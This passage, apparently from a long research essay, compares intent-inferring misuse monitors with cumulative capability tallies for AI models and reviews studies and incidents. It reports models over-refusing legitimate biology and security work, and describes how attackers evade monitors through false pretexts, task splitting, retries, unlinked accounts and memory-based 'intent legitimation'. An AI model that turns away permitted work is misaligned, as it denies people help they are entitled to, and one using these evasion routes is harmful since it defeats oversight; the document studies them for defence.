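The monitor that judged the tasks caught more harmful cases than any other monitor, but its flags were the worst timed. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and late ones were rare for every monitor.

The last column overstates the monitors' performance, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing which one gave the best timing. A provider has to fix its threshold in advance. When the researchers did so, using a separate set of harmless conversations, the share of first flags inside the window fell from 17% to 4% for the monitor that judged tasks and from 43% to 21% for the one that judged actions. The false-positive rate of the monitor that judged actions was 13%, above the limit.

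Much of the gap between those two monitors comes from how they were scored. The monitor that judges tasks can flag a user's message, but the scoring window always starts at the agent's reply. A flag on the request that leads to the first harmful act therefore comes one message too early and earns no credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the task-judging monitor's share rose from 17% to 41%, close to the other monitor's 43%.

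They also examined 21 flags that came more than one message too early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or looking for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a mistake.

I would not count those 18 as errors.

An intent estimate should rise when someone prepares a fraud. A tally should also rise if the agent hands over a usable forged document, because the user can keep it and send it some other way. The harm window leaves out such documents because it measures when the agent does damage, which neither an intent estimate nor a tally is designed to detect. The window is still useful to a provider that wants to interrupt an agent as late as it safely can.

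### What happens when the agent refuses

Tests with refusals separate intent from capability more cleanly. Pramod and colleagues copied each harmful conversation up to just before the agent's first harmful act, then had the agent refuse. They counted any flag on these copies as a false positive because the agent did no harm.

The monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most of the models tested, although their thresholds were set to flag only 10% of ordinary harmless conversations. The flags came from the preparation that the agent had already helped with, and almost never from the refusal itself.

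On the nine models where it had a usable threshold, the monitor that judged the user's tasks flagged between 82% and 99% of the copies. On most models it gave the refusal a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. When an agent declines a job because it looks like fraud, the monitor counts the refusal as further evidence of fraud.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. The user in each copy sends the same requests as in the original and has the same harmful goal, so an intent estimate that stays high is correct. Pramod and colleagues accept that flagging these copies is reasonable for a monitor tuned to the request, but they object that each flag takes time human reviewers could have spent on an attack that was succeeding.

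A tally would count only what the user had gained before the refusal. If that was only a public web search and an empty email account, the total would stay near zero. Nobody has run a tally on these copies, but they would test one well because the correct total differs so much from the correct intent estimate.

A monitor that treats a refusal as proof of misuse is flawed, because models refuse some harmless requests by mistake. If the monitor raises its estimate of misuse after a mistaken refusal, the same error both denies the user help and makes them look more suspicious.

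### Judging actions is not keeping a tally

Judging the agent's actions is similar to tracking cumulative capability in that both look at what the system did and give less weight to what the user said. But the monitor that judged actions kept no record of what the user had accumulated. It scored the latest step, and a conversation counted as flagged if any one step scored high enough. These results therefore don't show that tracking cumulative capability works better than inferring intent.

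The seriousness of an action and the amount it adds to a user's cumulative uplift can differ in either direction. If an agent sends a threatening message on a user's behalf, it does serious harm but teaches the user nothing, so the uplift tally doesn't change. Explaining part 5 of a dangerous project to someone who already has the other four parts completes the set, even though the explanation has legitimate uses. A monitor that rated only the explanation might let it through, unless the earlier conversation made the purpose obvious.

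The results show that the wording of the monitor's question matters a great deal, even with the same model and the same text. Anyone who builds a tally by asking a language model "what can this user now do?" should expect the same sensitivity and test several wordings.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have run an intent estimate and a capability tally on the same real accounts. Sun and colleagues come closest. They ran several kinds of monitor on the same simulated traffic, which included attack requests and matched harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality.

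In one monitor, adapted from Chen and colleagues' idea, a language model judges each new request along with a summary of earlier ones. The other three keep ledgers. The first uses a language model to file each request under the capability it asks for and then judge the collection. The second matches each request to the nearest of 365 known pieces and records the piece only if the service answers. The third pools everyone's requests in one ledger and has an exact list of which piece each request asks for, an advantage no provider would have.

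Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They fixed the thresholds in advance and gave the attacker one attempt at each piece. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many of the matched harmless requests each monitor blocked.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeed, familiar tasks | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks that succeed, new tasks | Harmless requests blocked |
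|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a summary of past requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Ledger filed and judged by a model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger matched to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact ledger pooled across all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No monitor in the table stopped many attacks while staying within the limits. The judge stopped many attacks on new tasks, but it also blocked almost two-thirds of the harmless requests.

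With more than 11 harmless requests for each attack request, every monitor that stayed within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks. The monitors differed more clearly in an easier setting, with only one matched harmless request for each attack request. There, attacks on new tasks succeeded 40% of the time against the judge and 65% against the model-written ledger. This is only weak evidence in favour of the judge, because the success rates rose to 84% and 100% with five attempts at each piece.

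The ledgers failed for two reasons. Identifying which piece a request asked for was fairly easy, and most methods separated requests for the listed pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. Judging whether a set of requests was enough to complete a task was harder. A language model asked to judge this directly had an AUC of 0.758, and catching every complete set meant wrongly flagging 48% of the incomplete ones.

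The other reason, which is unrelated to counting, is that the attacker in this study can use identities that the service cannot connect. A separate ledger for each user therefore never fills up, while a pooled ledger mixes the attacker's answers with those of other users. Sun and colleagues also calculated the result for an ideal ledger that contains exactly the answers the attacker holds. It stops every attack and blocks no harmless requests.

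That perfect score depends on the test's design, in which no harmless user ever collects all the pieces of a forbidden task. The test includes nobody like the vaccine researcher, who needs the complete set for a good reason and would be blocked at the last piece. The study shows that an accurate tally blocks no harmless users when only attackers want the whole set, but it doesn't measure how many would be blocked if other people wanted it too.

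A fair comparison would use histories that the service can link to one person, including the answers. It would need to cover attackers, ordinary users, and specialists who need the same dangerous parts for legitimate work. Researchers could then run both monitors at the same false-positive rate and measure how many attackers each one stopped before the closure point and how often it stopped specialists. Specialists are the hardest group to simulate because their requests have to be as complete as an attacker's.

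### Artificial conversations

Nearly all the text in these tests came from language models, which can leave clues that a monitor would never find in real traffic. Sun and colleagues found that every matched harmless request in their data began with the same 162 characters, which the original attack requests didn't. A simple word-matching monitor separated the two sources almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. When they deleted the shared opening, the monitor's AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance. They had designed their main comparison so that a monitor couldn't use this clue to tell which requests belonged to the attacker.

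Pramod and colleagues also worried that the conversations might contain clues, because Gemma had been given the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's side. They had it rewrite 50 conversations without the goal, and the monitor did about as well as before. This rules out one kind of clue, though there may be others. Language models also labelled the message where each harm window opens. A model from a different company relabelled 40 of the conversations and picked exactly the same message in 27.

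The histories are also short or loosely assembled. Harmful conversations in the main version of Pramod and colleagues' test average about 30 messages. Brown and colleagues' simulated users have up to 400 requests, but these are random samples of questions rather than one person's work on a project. Real users change subject, return to old problems and share accounts with colleagues, and none of the three studies includes a year of such use.

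### Too many attacks, and attackers who don't adapt

A 10% false-positive limit is far too loose for a public service, where attacks are rare, but tightening it can do more than lower recall. At a 2% limit in Pramod and colleagues' test, five of the six main results on Gemma had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations had the highest score.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a later monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and looks for suspicious groups, which again is closer to estimating intent than to counting capability. On 50 attack tasks hidden in 100 times as much harmless traffic, it caught 65.8% of attacks, while a standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. Its advantage was larger with only ten times as much harmless traffic. Real services have a far smaller share of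 attacks than either test, so the advantage might shrink further.

The attackers in most of these tests also follow a fixed plan. Brown and colleagues' attacker hides harmful questions among ordinary ones but doesn't learn from being flagged. Pramod and colleagues tested an attacker that does learn and gave it up to five attempts, but it rarely escaped detection. On split-up tasks, it got past the monitor that judged the user's tasks in two of 40 cases and never got past the one that judged actions. But this attacker could change only how the agent described its work, not the user's requests or the agent's tool calls. A real user can rewrite every request but can't change the agent's description of its work.

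Pramod and colleagues point out that stronger attackers do much better in other tests. SLEIGHT-Bench, from 2026, is a collection of 40 attacks in which the AI agent itself is the adversary. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with a false-positive rate of 1%, missed 20 of the 40 on all ten tries. An agent that plans its own actions can fit them to its cover story, which a human user can do only indirectly.

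Retries are a more ordinary threat. In the conditions most favourable to the defender, Sun and colleagues' ledger of known pieces stopped every attack when the attacker could try each piece only once, but 99% of attacks succeeded with a single retry. The attacker needed to know only whether the service had answered, which any user can see.

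## Ordinary users and dual-use researchers

Language models wrote nearly all the harmless conversations in these tests, so we can learn little from the results about how real people who mean no harm set off a monitor. Inferring intent tends to wrongly flag people whose words resemble an attacker's, while tracking capability flags people who have learned a lot of hazardous material for honest reasons. A vaccine researcher can belong to both groups.

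### Harmless people who sound dangerous

Hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned accounts over such exchanges. Some of those users may have been planning harm, but curiosity about a new model would produce the same burst of questions. Experts who read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate, so a tally of cumulative uplift would also have risen for some of these users, though it would have stayed low for anyone who received only what an encyclopedia contains.

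Fiction misleads a monitor that infers intent more than one that tallies capability uplift. TRACE lists a fictional frame as a cue because attackers use it as a disguise, but a crime novelist shows the same cue in every conversation. The novelist only needs a scene that readers will believe, so a vague answer is enough and working instructions are unnecessary. The tally barely rises unless the model supplies such instructions.

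People who defend computer networks have to use the vocabulary of attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a college contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The models turned down 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

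Explaining an honest request can make a model more likely to refuse it, even though a missing explanation can also look suspicious. In the contest, students who mentioned that they had permission, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. They may have been asking about more sensitive tasks, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and sent the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models had probably learned that attackers often claim permission, although everyone who claimed it in this contest was telling the truth.

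Those models are old, and they judged each request alone. A monitor with access to a team's whole history, including hours of defensive work, might do much better.

### Honest work that fills the tally

A tally that records only what the answers contain is unaffected by how questions are phrased, but it grows the longer someone uses the service. Suppose a toxicologist's ordinary work involves hazardous help worth 2 points a year, and the limit is 8, as in the five-part project. The toxicologist notices nothing for four years. After that, the service withholds every answer that would add a point, for as long as the record lasts. An intent monitor that wrongly flags 1% of toxicologists each year, independently, would flag about 10% of them over a decade, while the tally would restrict all of them.

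A wrong flag from an intent monitor harms the person more, though, because it implies suspicion of wrongdoing and may lead the provider to ban them or call the police. A full tally doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the toxicologist loses some answers but keeps the account. The provider could also name the entries that used up the allowance, which would make the decision easier to contest but would show an attacker which parts matter.

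Testing whether a user has enough information to cause a specific harm, instead of adding points, protects users with broad interests, but this protection weakens as they learn more. Someone who has received 10 pieces of hazardous information holds 45 pairs of them, while someone with 100 pieces holds 4,950 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is enough for some harm, and the pairs are independent, the first user has about a 0.4% chance of holding such a pair and the second has a 39% chance. Ten times as much information therefore makes a false alarm nearly 90 times as likely. The risk grows even faster for harms that need three pieces.

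In June 2026, an anonymous biologist writing in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* imagined a future in which "merely having a preexisting history of interest in biology" leads to a refusal of every query. The biologist was guessing where the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which screened each prompt as it arrived, might lead. A cumulative tally would come close to producing that outcome if it counted a user's questions about biology instead of the hazardous help the user had received.

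### Should entries expire?

If entries lapsed after three years, the toxicologist's total would level off at 6 points and never reach the limit. But the impostor could get parts 1 to 4, worth 7 points, wait for those entries to lapse, and then ask for part 5. With expiry, the 8-point limit would apply to any three-year period rather than to a user's whole history.

The possibility that users forget what they were told is a poor reason to let entries expire. People do not forget at a predictable rate, and a user who saves an answer in a file does not need to remember it.

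A better reason is that information can lose its value. Instructions for attacking a particular software flaw become nearly useless once most people have installed the fix, so a provider could then delete that entry for everyone. It could also delete the entry for part 4 of the project once an equally good explanation is available from a free model. Part 5 may stay hard to find for decades, and an entry for it would still be accurate after ten years.

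There is still a case for a long expiry period, which is much easier to defend than one of a few weeks. An attacker who has to wait three years may give up or make a mistake, and open models may catch up in the meantime. UK AISI estimates that open models lag by four to eight months, which suggests that by the third year the provider might be withholding something an attacker could have downloaded in the first year.

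A provider's data retention rules can limit how far back it tracks a user's cumulative uplift. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, users of Fable 5 must accept that Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days. If a provider deleted chats after a month and kept no separate tally, it would have no record of any uplift before then.

### Three researchers who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in biology. Cases 1 and 3 mainly concern resellers that gave many customers access to Claude, and cases 2, 4 and 5 each concern one researcher. Anthropic withheld the names, countries and biological agents. It described the people involved as working scientists and said it was not asserting that they intended harm.

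In case 2, a researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Such knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early or help someone create one. The researcher worked in a credible institutional setting but disguised their connection to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, which helped with the scientific literature, planning, data analysis and writing.

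Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic examined the exchanges and estimated that the uplift was limited, and substantially lower than a stronger model would have given. It called the help primarily clerical assistance with data analysis, study ideas and study design. "Clerical" is an odd word for helping to design a study, and Anthropic had no way to measure how far the researcher would have got without Claude. But the researcher could apparently do expert-level biology, which these models could not, so a small gain is plausible.

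The case shows that counting messages can overstate uplift, because thousands of them added little capability. Weighting messages by how much they would help an imagined novice could also make the total misleadingly high, since a novice might have learned a great deal from the same conversations.

The researcher in case 4 used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules from several groups of animals, and then a program to design improved versions. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the molecules could also have led to agents that paralyse people, and the researcher cited articles on the dual-use nature of such design work. In case 5, a researcher redesigned various toxins by computer, largely with medical aims and as part of a national research programme. The researcher told Claude to keep the identity of some materials vague in progress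 reports.

Anthropic's biology classifier let through most of the work in cases 4 and 5, and Anthropic writes that this was by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers in these cases were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A tally built from a list of known weapons would probably have missed this work too, because the compounds were new.

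Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on which regions it serves. The ban did not depend on the users' intent or on how much help Claude had given them. The same rule would have excluded someone in the same city who used Claude only to write poetry, but not a researcher at a university in a supported country doing the same work as the banned users. Evading the restriction is also weak evidence of intent, because anyone in an unsupported region has to do it to use Claude for any purpose.

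### The argument that nobody can read intent here

Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

The argument starts from the fact that biology is dual-use. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, also stresses this point in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic argues that skilled actors hide their aims, so an open statement of harmful intent is often a sign of an amateur.

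Users may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to produce biological weapons, and most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research. A monitor that inferred such a scientist's intent perfectly would find nothing harmful and miss the danger. A capability tally avoids this problem because it counts the help regardless of what the scientist believes, but it would also count help given to people whose work really is defensive.

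The cases are good evidence that the text of a technical request is often not enough to determine what the user intends, which is a narrower claim than the one Anthropic makes. Evidence from outside the request can still help a monitor judge intent. Anthropic used such evidence in case 1, where its concern grew because a military institute was going to carry out the research. The cases also can't show how often a monitor would misjudge researchers like these, because Anthropic never established what these researchers intended.

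Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research in case 1 into a weapon. The published evidence fits Klein's account better than Weber's. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, argues that the risk of misuse doesn't mean dual-use research should stop, and that readers should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them.

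### Roughly 35 research efforts

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

An intent monitor that treated a tie to such an institution as strong evidence of malice, and flagged everyone with one, would have been wrong at least 18 times in 35, because more than half of the efforts in this group were ordinary science. It would have been wrong more often if some of the dual-use work was honest too. The tie may still raise the odds of malice, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate by how much, because the company gives no matching figure for users without one.

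Short summaries of the findings easily obscure the difference between what was blocked and what was allowed. Thousands of messages went through in case 2, and the classifier allowed most of the work in cases 4 and 5, but Gounder (2026) states in the subtitle of *Anthropic report* that the company "blocked five concerning chats".

### What cautious filters cost researchers

No published study appears to have followed honest researchers for months under either kind of monitor. The available figures come from single tasks and show how much legitimate work a cautious provider is willing to block.

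In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions kept the same kind of task but used different proteins: one used a human protein with no known hazard, one used a protein from a serious pathogen, and one used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, they sent every version five times to each of 19 models. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

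| Model | Harmless human protein | Protein from a serious pathogen | Toxin or tightly controlled organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused everything in the last column, so Opus 4.7's extra caution could not improve on that. Of all 19 models, Grok 4.20 best separated the harmless requests from the most sensitive ones. GPT-5.5 refused requests about harmless human proteins slightly more often than requests about pathogens, which is hard to justify on grounds of risk.

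Weidener and colleagues count refusals in the last column as successes, but those requests also had a legitimate research setting. The vaccine researcher's requests belong in that column, so a model that refuses everything there protects the public from the impostor but also turns the researcher away.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether safeguards stop the right requests. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in work on antivenom. One of the invented tasks was to produce an unnamed protein that, according to the attached data file, was a toxin.

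Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hidden hazards. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), so the systems differed much more in caution than in how well they could tell the tasks apart. With GPT-5.5, a filter outside the model blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

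The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the experts wrote the hidden-hazard tasks to avoid alarming words. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. Still, a real attacker would avoid alarming words too, and an honest biologist has no reason to. A tally based on the agent's output would be more likely to detect the toxin, if it could recognise one from its sequence.

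Researchers' complaints fit these numbers. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models how a soap-like compound breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step in finding an infection from its DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick graded the best answers from two of the open models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75% (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026, bede.im).

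Constantinides and Quick write that, in a single week, Claude refused to answer a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. They conclude that researchers in affected fields need a backup model. When researchers move some of their work to another provider's model, the original provider loses records it needs both to track cumulative uplift and to infer intent.

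Restrictions can also hinder public health work. Digital Trends relays a report that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handling information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The article does not say how much time they lost.

### The providers' reply

Anthropic does not dispute that its filters block harmless work. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, a representative acknowledged that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). In August, Anthropic wrote that it had known the broad filter would frustrate biologists but chose it because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

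The improved filter still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The August update mainly helped students, healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and promised separate access for verified researchers.

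This is a good defence of a cautious launch, but it is weaker for a lasting policy because the harm to research grows with every month the restriction stays in place. The anonymous biologist at cremieux.xyz also objects that outsiders cannot inspect the biological tests on which Anthropic bases its claims of danger. Publishing those tests in full could be hazardous, but without some outside check, the researchers whose work is held back have to take the benefit of the restrictions on trust.

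According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's leaders have resisted turning away biology questions on a large scale because people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. In practice, the companies may differ less than this suggests, since GPT-5.5 refused well over half of the harmless protein-design requests that Weidener and colleagues sent it.

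## Attackers who present themselves as legitimate

Providers could spare honest researchers many of these refusals if they could trust what users say about themselves, but an impostor can give any explanation an honest user would.

### A stated purpose costs nothing

A China-linked attacker asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in a computer system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a contest for practising hacking, and Gemini gave useful help. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the attacker later began many requests with remarks such as "I am working on a CTF problem". An Iranian state-sponsored group tried other stories, including a final university project and a paper on cybersecurity.

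Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. Anyone can claim to be in a contest, so the claim is weak evidence of legitimacy. If attackers learn that the claim works and make it more often than real contestants do, it raises the odds of malice.

A monitor can block some false claims without turning away many honest users. Guida and colleagues tested their system on 16 attacks that relied on false authority, such as posing as the model's developer. It blocked 12 of them and none of 10 harmless messages that mentioned a role. With so few tests, the true block rate for such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 90%. Most of the attacks that got through claimed invented professional credentials, and the system accepts such claims by design. A monitor could instead let these messages through but ignore the claim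 when deciding how much to help.

### Signals that are costly to fake

Evidence of good faith is stronger when it is harder for attackers to produce than for honest people. Examples include a university's confirmation that someone works in its virology department and a user's long, consistent record of vaccine work.

In the earlier example, 1,000 genuine researchers and 10 impostors have identical records. If an employer will vouch for 800 of the researchers but only one of the impostors, the odds that a user with an employer's confirmation is an impostor are 1 to 800, down from 1 to 100. Among users without confirmation, the odds rise to 9 to 200, or about 1 to 22. The 200 genuine researchers whom no employer will vouch for, perhaps because they work independently, therefore look more suspicious than before.

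If five impostors can buy or steal a confirmation, the odds that a confirmed user is an impostor rise to 1 to 160. Confirmation still helps, but much less. Attackers also have more reason to forge one as the provider gives it more weight, because it unlocks more.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a criminal group that used software to pass automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the verified accounts for later use. The group also sent victims to a fake verification site that relayed everything to the real one, so when a victim completed a genuine identity check, the group captured the verified session. AI providers should expect the same methods, and some groups have already tried to get into programmes that give trusted users access to restricted models.

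A long record of good behaviour is hard to fake, but an attacker can steal it along with the account. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners, so a monitor that gave those customers credit for their record would have given it to the hacker too. Attackers can also buy stolen keys and accounts, along with the records attached to them, on an established resale market.

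An insider with a real laboratory job can pass every employment check without forging anything, and may have been honest when the check took place. Someone with a real record of useful work can also commit crimes. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, and had also broken into and extorted both companies.

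Signals of legitimacy that take a lot of work to fake are better at keeping out attackers with few resources than the best-equipped ones. Six months of convincing vaccine work would put off most amateurs, but a government programme could assign someone to do it.

### The false security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that relied on a claim of legitimacy that took no effort to make. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

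The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Companies do hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, so their requests were consistent with the story. An authorised tester differs from a spy mainly in having the owner's permission, which no one can verify from a technical request.

The group's software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Claude carried them out without access to the wider plan. This made the false story easier to maintain, because each task could be explained as routine testing.

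Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but that the cover story had worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It does not say which measurement led to the detection. A long attack would raise both the estimate of malicious intent and the tally of help supplied, so the case doesn't show that either method works better.

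The length of the operation alone would not have separated the spies from real testers, who may also work for days. But the spies also had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, which a client who wanted its weaknesses fixed would have little reason to request. An intent monitor that could connect this task with the earlier ones would have had good evidence against their claim to be testers.

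The operators' cover story would not have affected a capability tally at any point, but the tally would have risen in much the same way for an authorised tester. It could also have been too high, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that turned out not to work. A tally based on these reports without verification would have included access the operators did not have.

### When an honest history excuses a harmful request

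A user's history can mislead an AI system even if everything in it is true. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember earlier conversations. In one example, an assistant remembered that a user liked hiking, treated a harmful request as an innocent question about campfires, and gave detailed instructions. They call it "intent legitimation" when a harmless history leads the model to infer a harmless purpose.

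The researchers gave assistants the conversation histories of ten invented people, covering subjects such as work, hobbies and future plans. They then asked harmful questions in eight categories, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Each assistant could retrieve three memories per question. For comparison, they asked each model the same questions with no information about the user. An automatic judge counted the harmful answers, and its judgments closely matched people's on a sample.

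The table shows the average share of questions that got a harmful answer. The last column gives the range across five memory systems.

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memory increased the rate of harmful answers in every combination, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. The absolute increases ranged from under 4 to about 22 percentage points.

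A second experiment suggests that whether extra text in the prompt weakened the models' caution depended on what the text said. Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, depression or loneliness. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme and stayed about the same or fell in the others.

The effect was larger when a harmful request sounded like something the user would say. Another model rewrote the requests to fit each person's life, producing 1,986 of them. Qwen3-235B, the one model shown in detail, answered these about as often as the ordinary requests without memory, but much more often with it. The increase was greatest for a character who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

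Some of this inference is reasonable, since a hiker who asks about fires is more likely than a random person to be planning a campfire. But the questions in this test asked for harmful help, and a user's hobby does not make a harmful answer safe. A harmful answer about self-harm can still hurt a user with depression, even if that user is correctly judged to mean no harm to others.

The models tested were assistants deciding how to answer, and a separate monitor instructed to look for misuse might resist the effect. The models are also old by now, and the histories were partly synthetic. Still, the result is a warning for any monitor that uses a long record as evidence of good faith. An impostor could choose a history to match the request, and the vaccine researcher's would be a good choice, whereas nobody in the study planted the memories to deceive the model.

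A simple reminder reduced the problem. Before the model used its memories, the system identified those that might excuse the request and told the model not to treat them as justification. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate of harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with one memory system and from 29.7% to 24.1% with another, but the second system also became noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions about the user's past.

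### People who don't know what the project is for

Some people who contribute to a harmful project believe its cover story, as most researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme did. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of the programme who defected to the United States in 1992. He described scientists who learned its real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

Suppose the vaccine researcher in the five-part project does not know that a supervisor passes every result to a weapons team. A correct estimate of harmful intent stays low until the researcher is promoted and finds out. It then rises sharply, even though the researcher may ask the same questions as the day before and the capability tally has not changed.

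However, a tally can miss a programme that divides its work among many people. If five scientists each ask for a different part, the highest total on any record is 5 points and nobody reaches the limit. The five records together include everything the programme received, but the provider can combine them only if it can link the scientists.

A provider could instead estimate the purpose of the project, using facts such as who pays for it and who will receive the results. The scientist's messages may contain few of these facts, because the scientist may not know them. A model that helps with one isolated task has the same limited view, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

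### Judging the answer more than the person

OpenAI has changed how it trains its models so that their responses depend less on guessing the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why models trained the older way were easy to mislead. They asked o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material at a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

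The new method is called safe-completion training. It first uses examples to teach the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model according to a simple formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a useful general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without giving dangerous detail. For requests that could assist crime or violence, the test under the safety rules is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier.

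Intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the rules require the model to withhold even general information that it could give to someone else.

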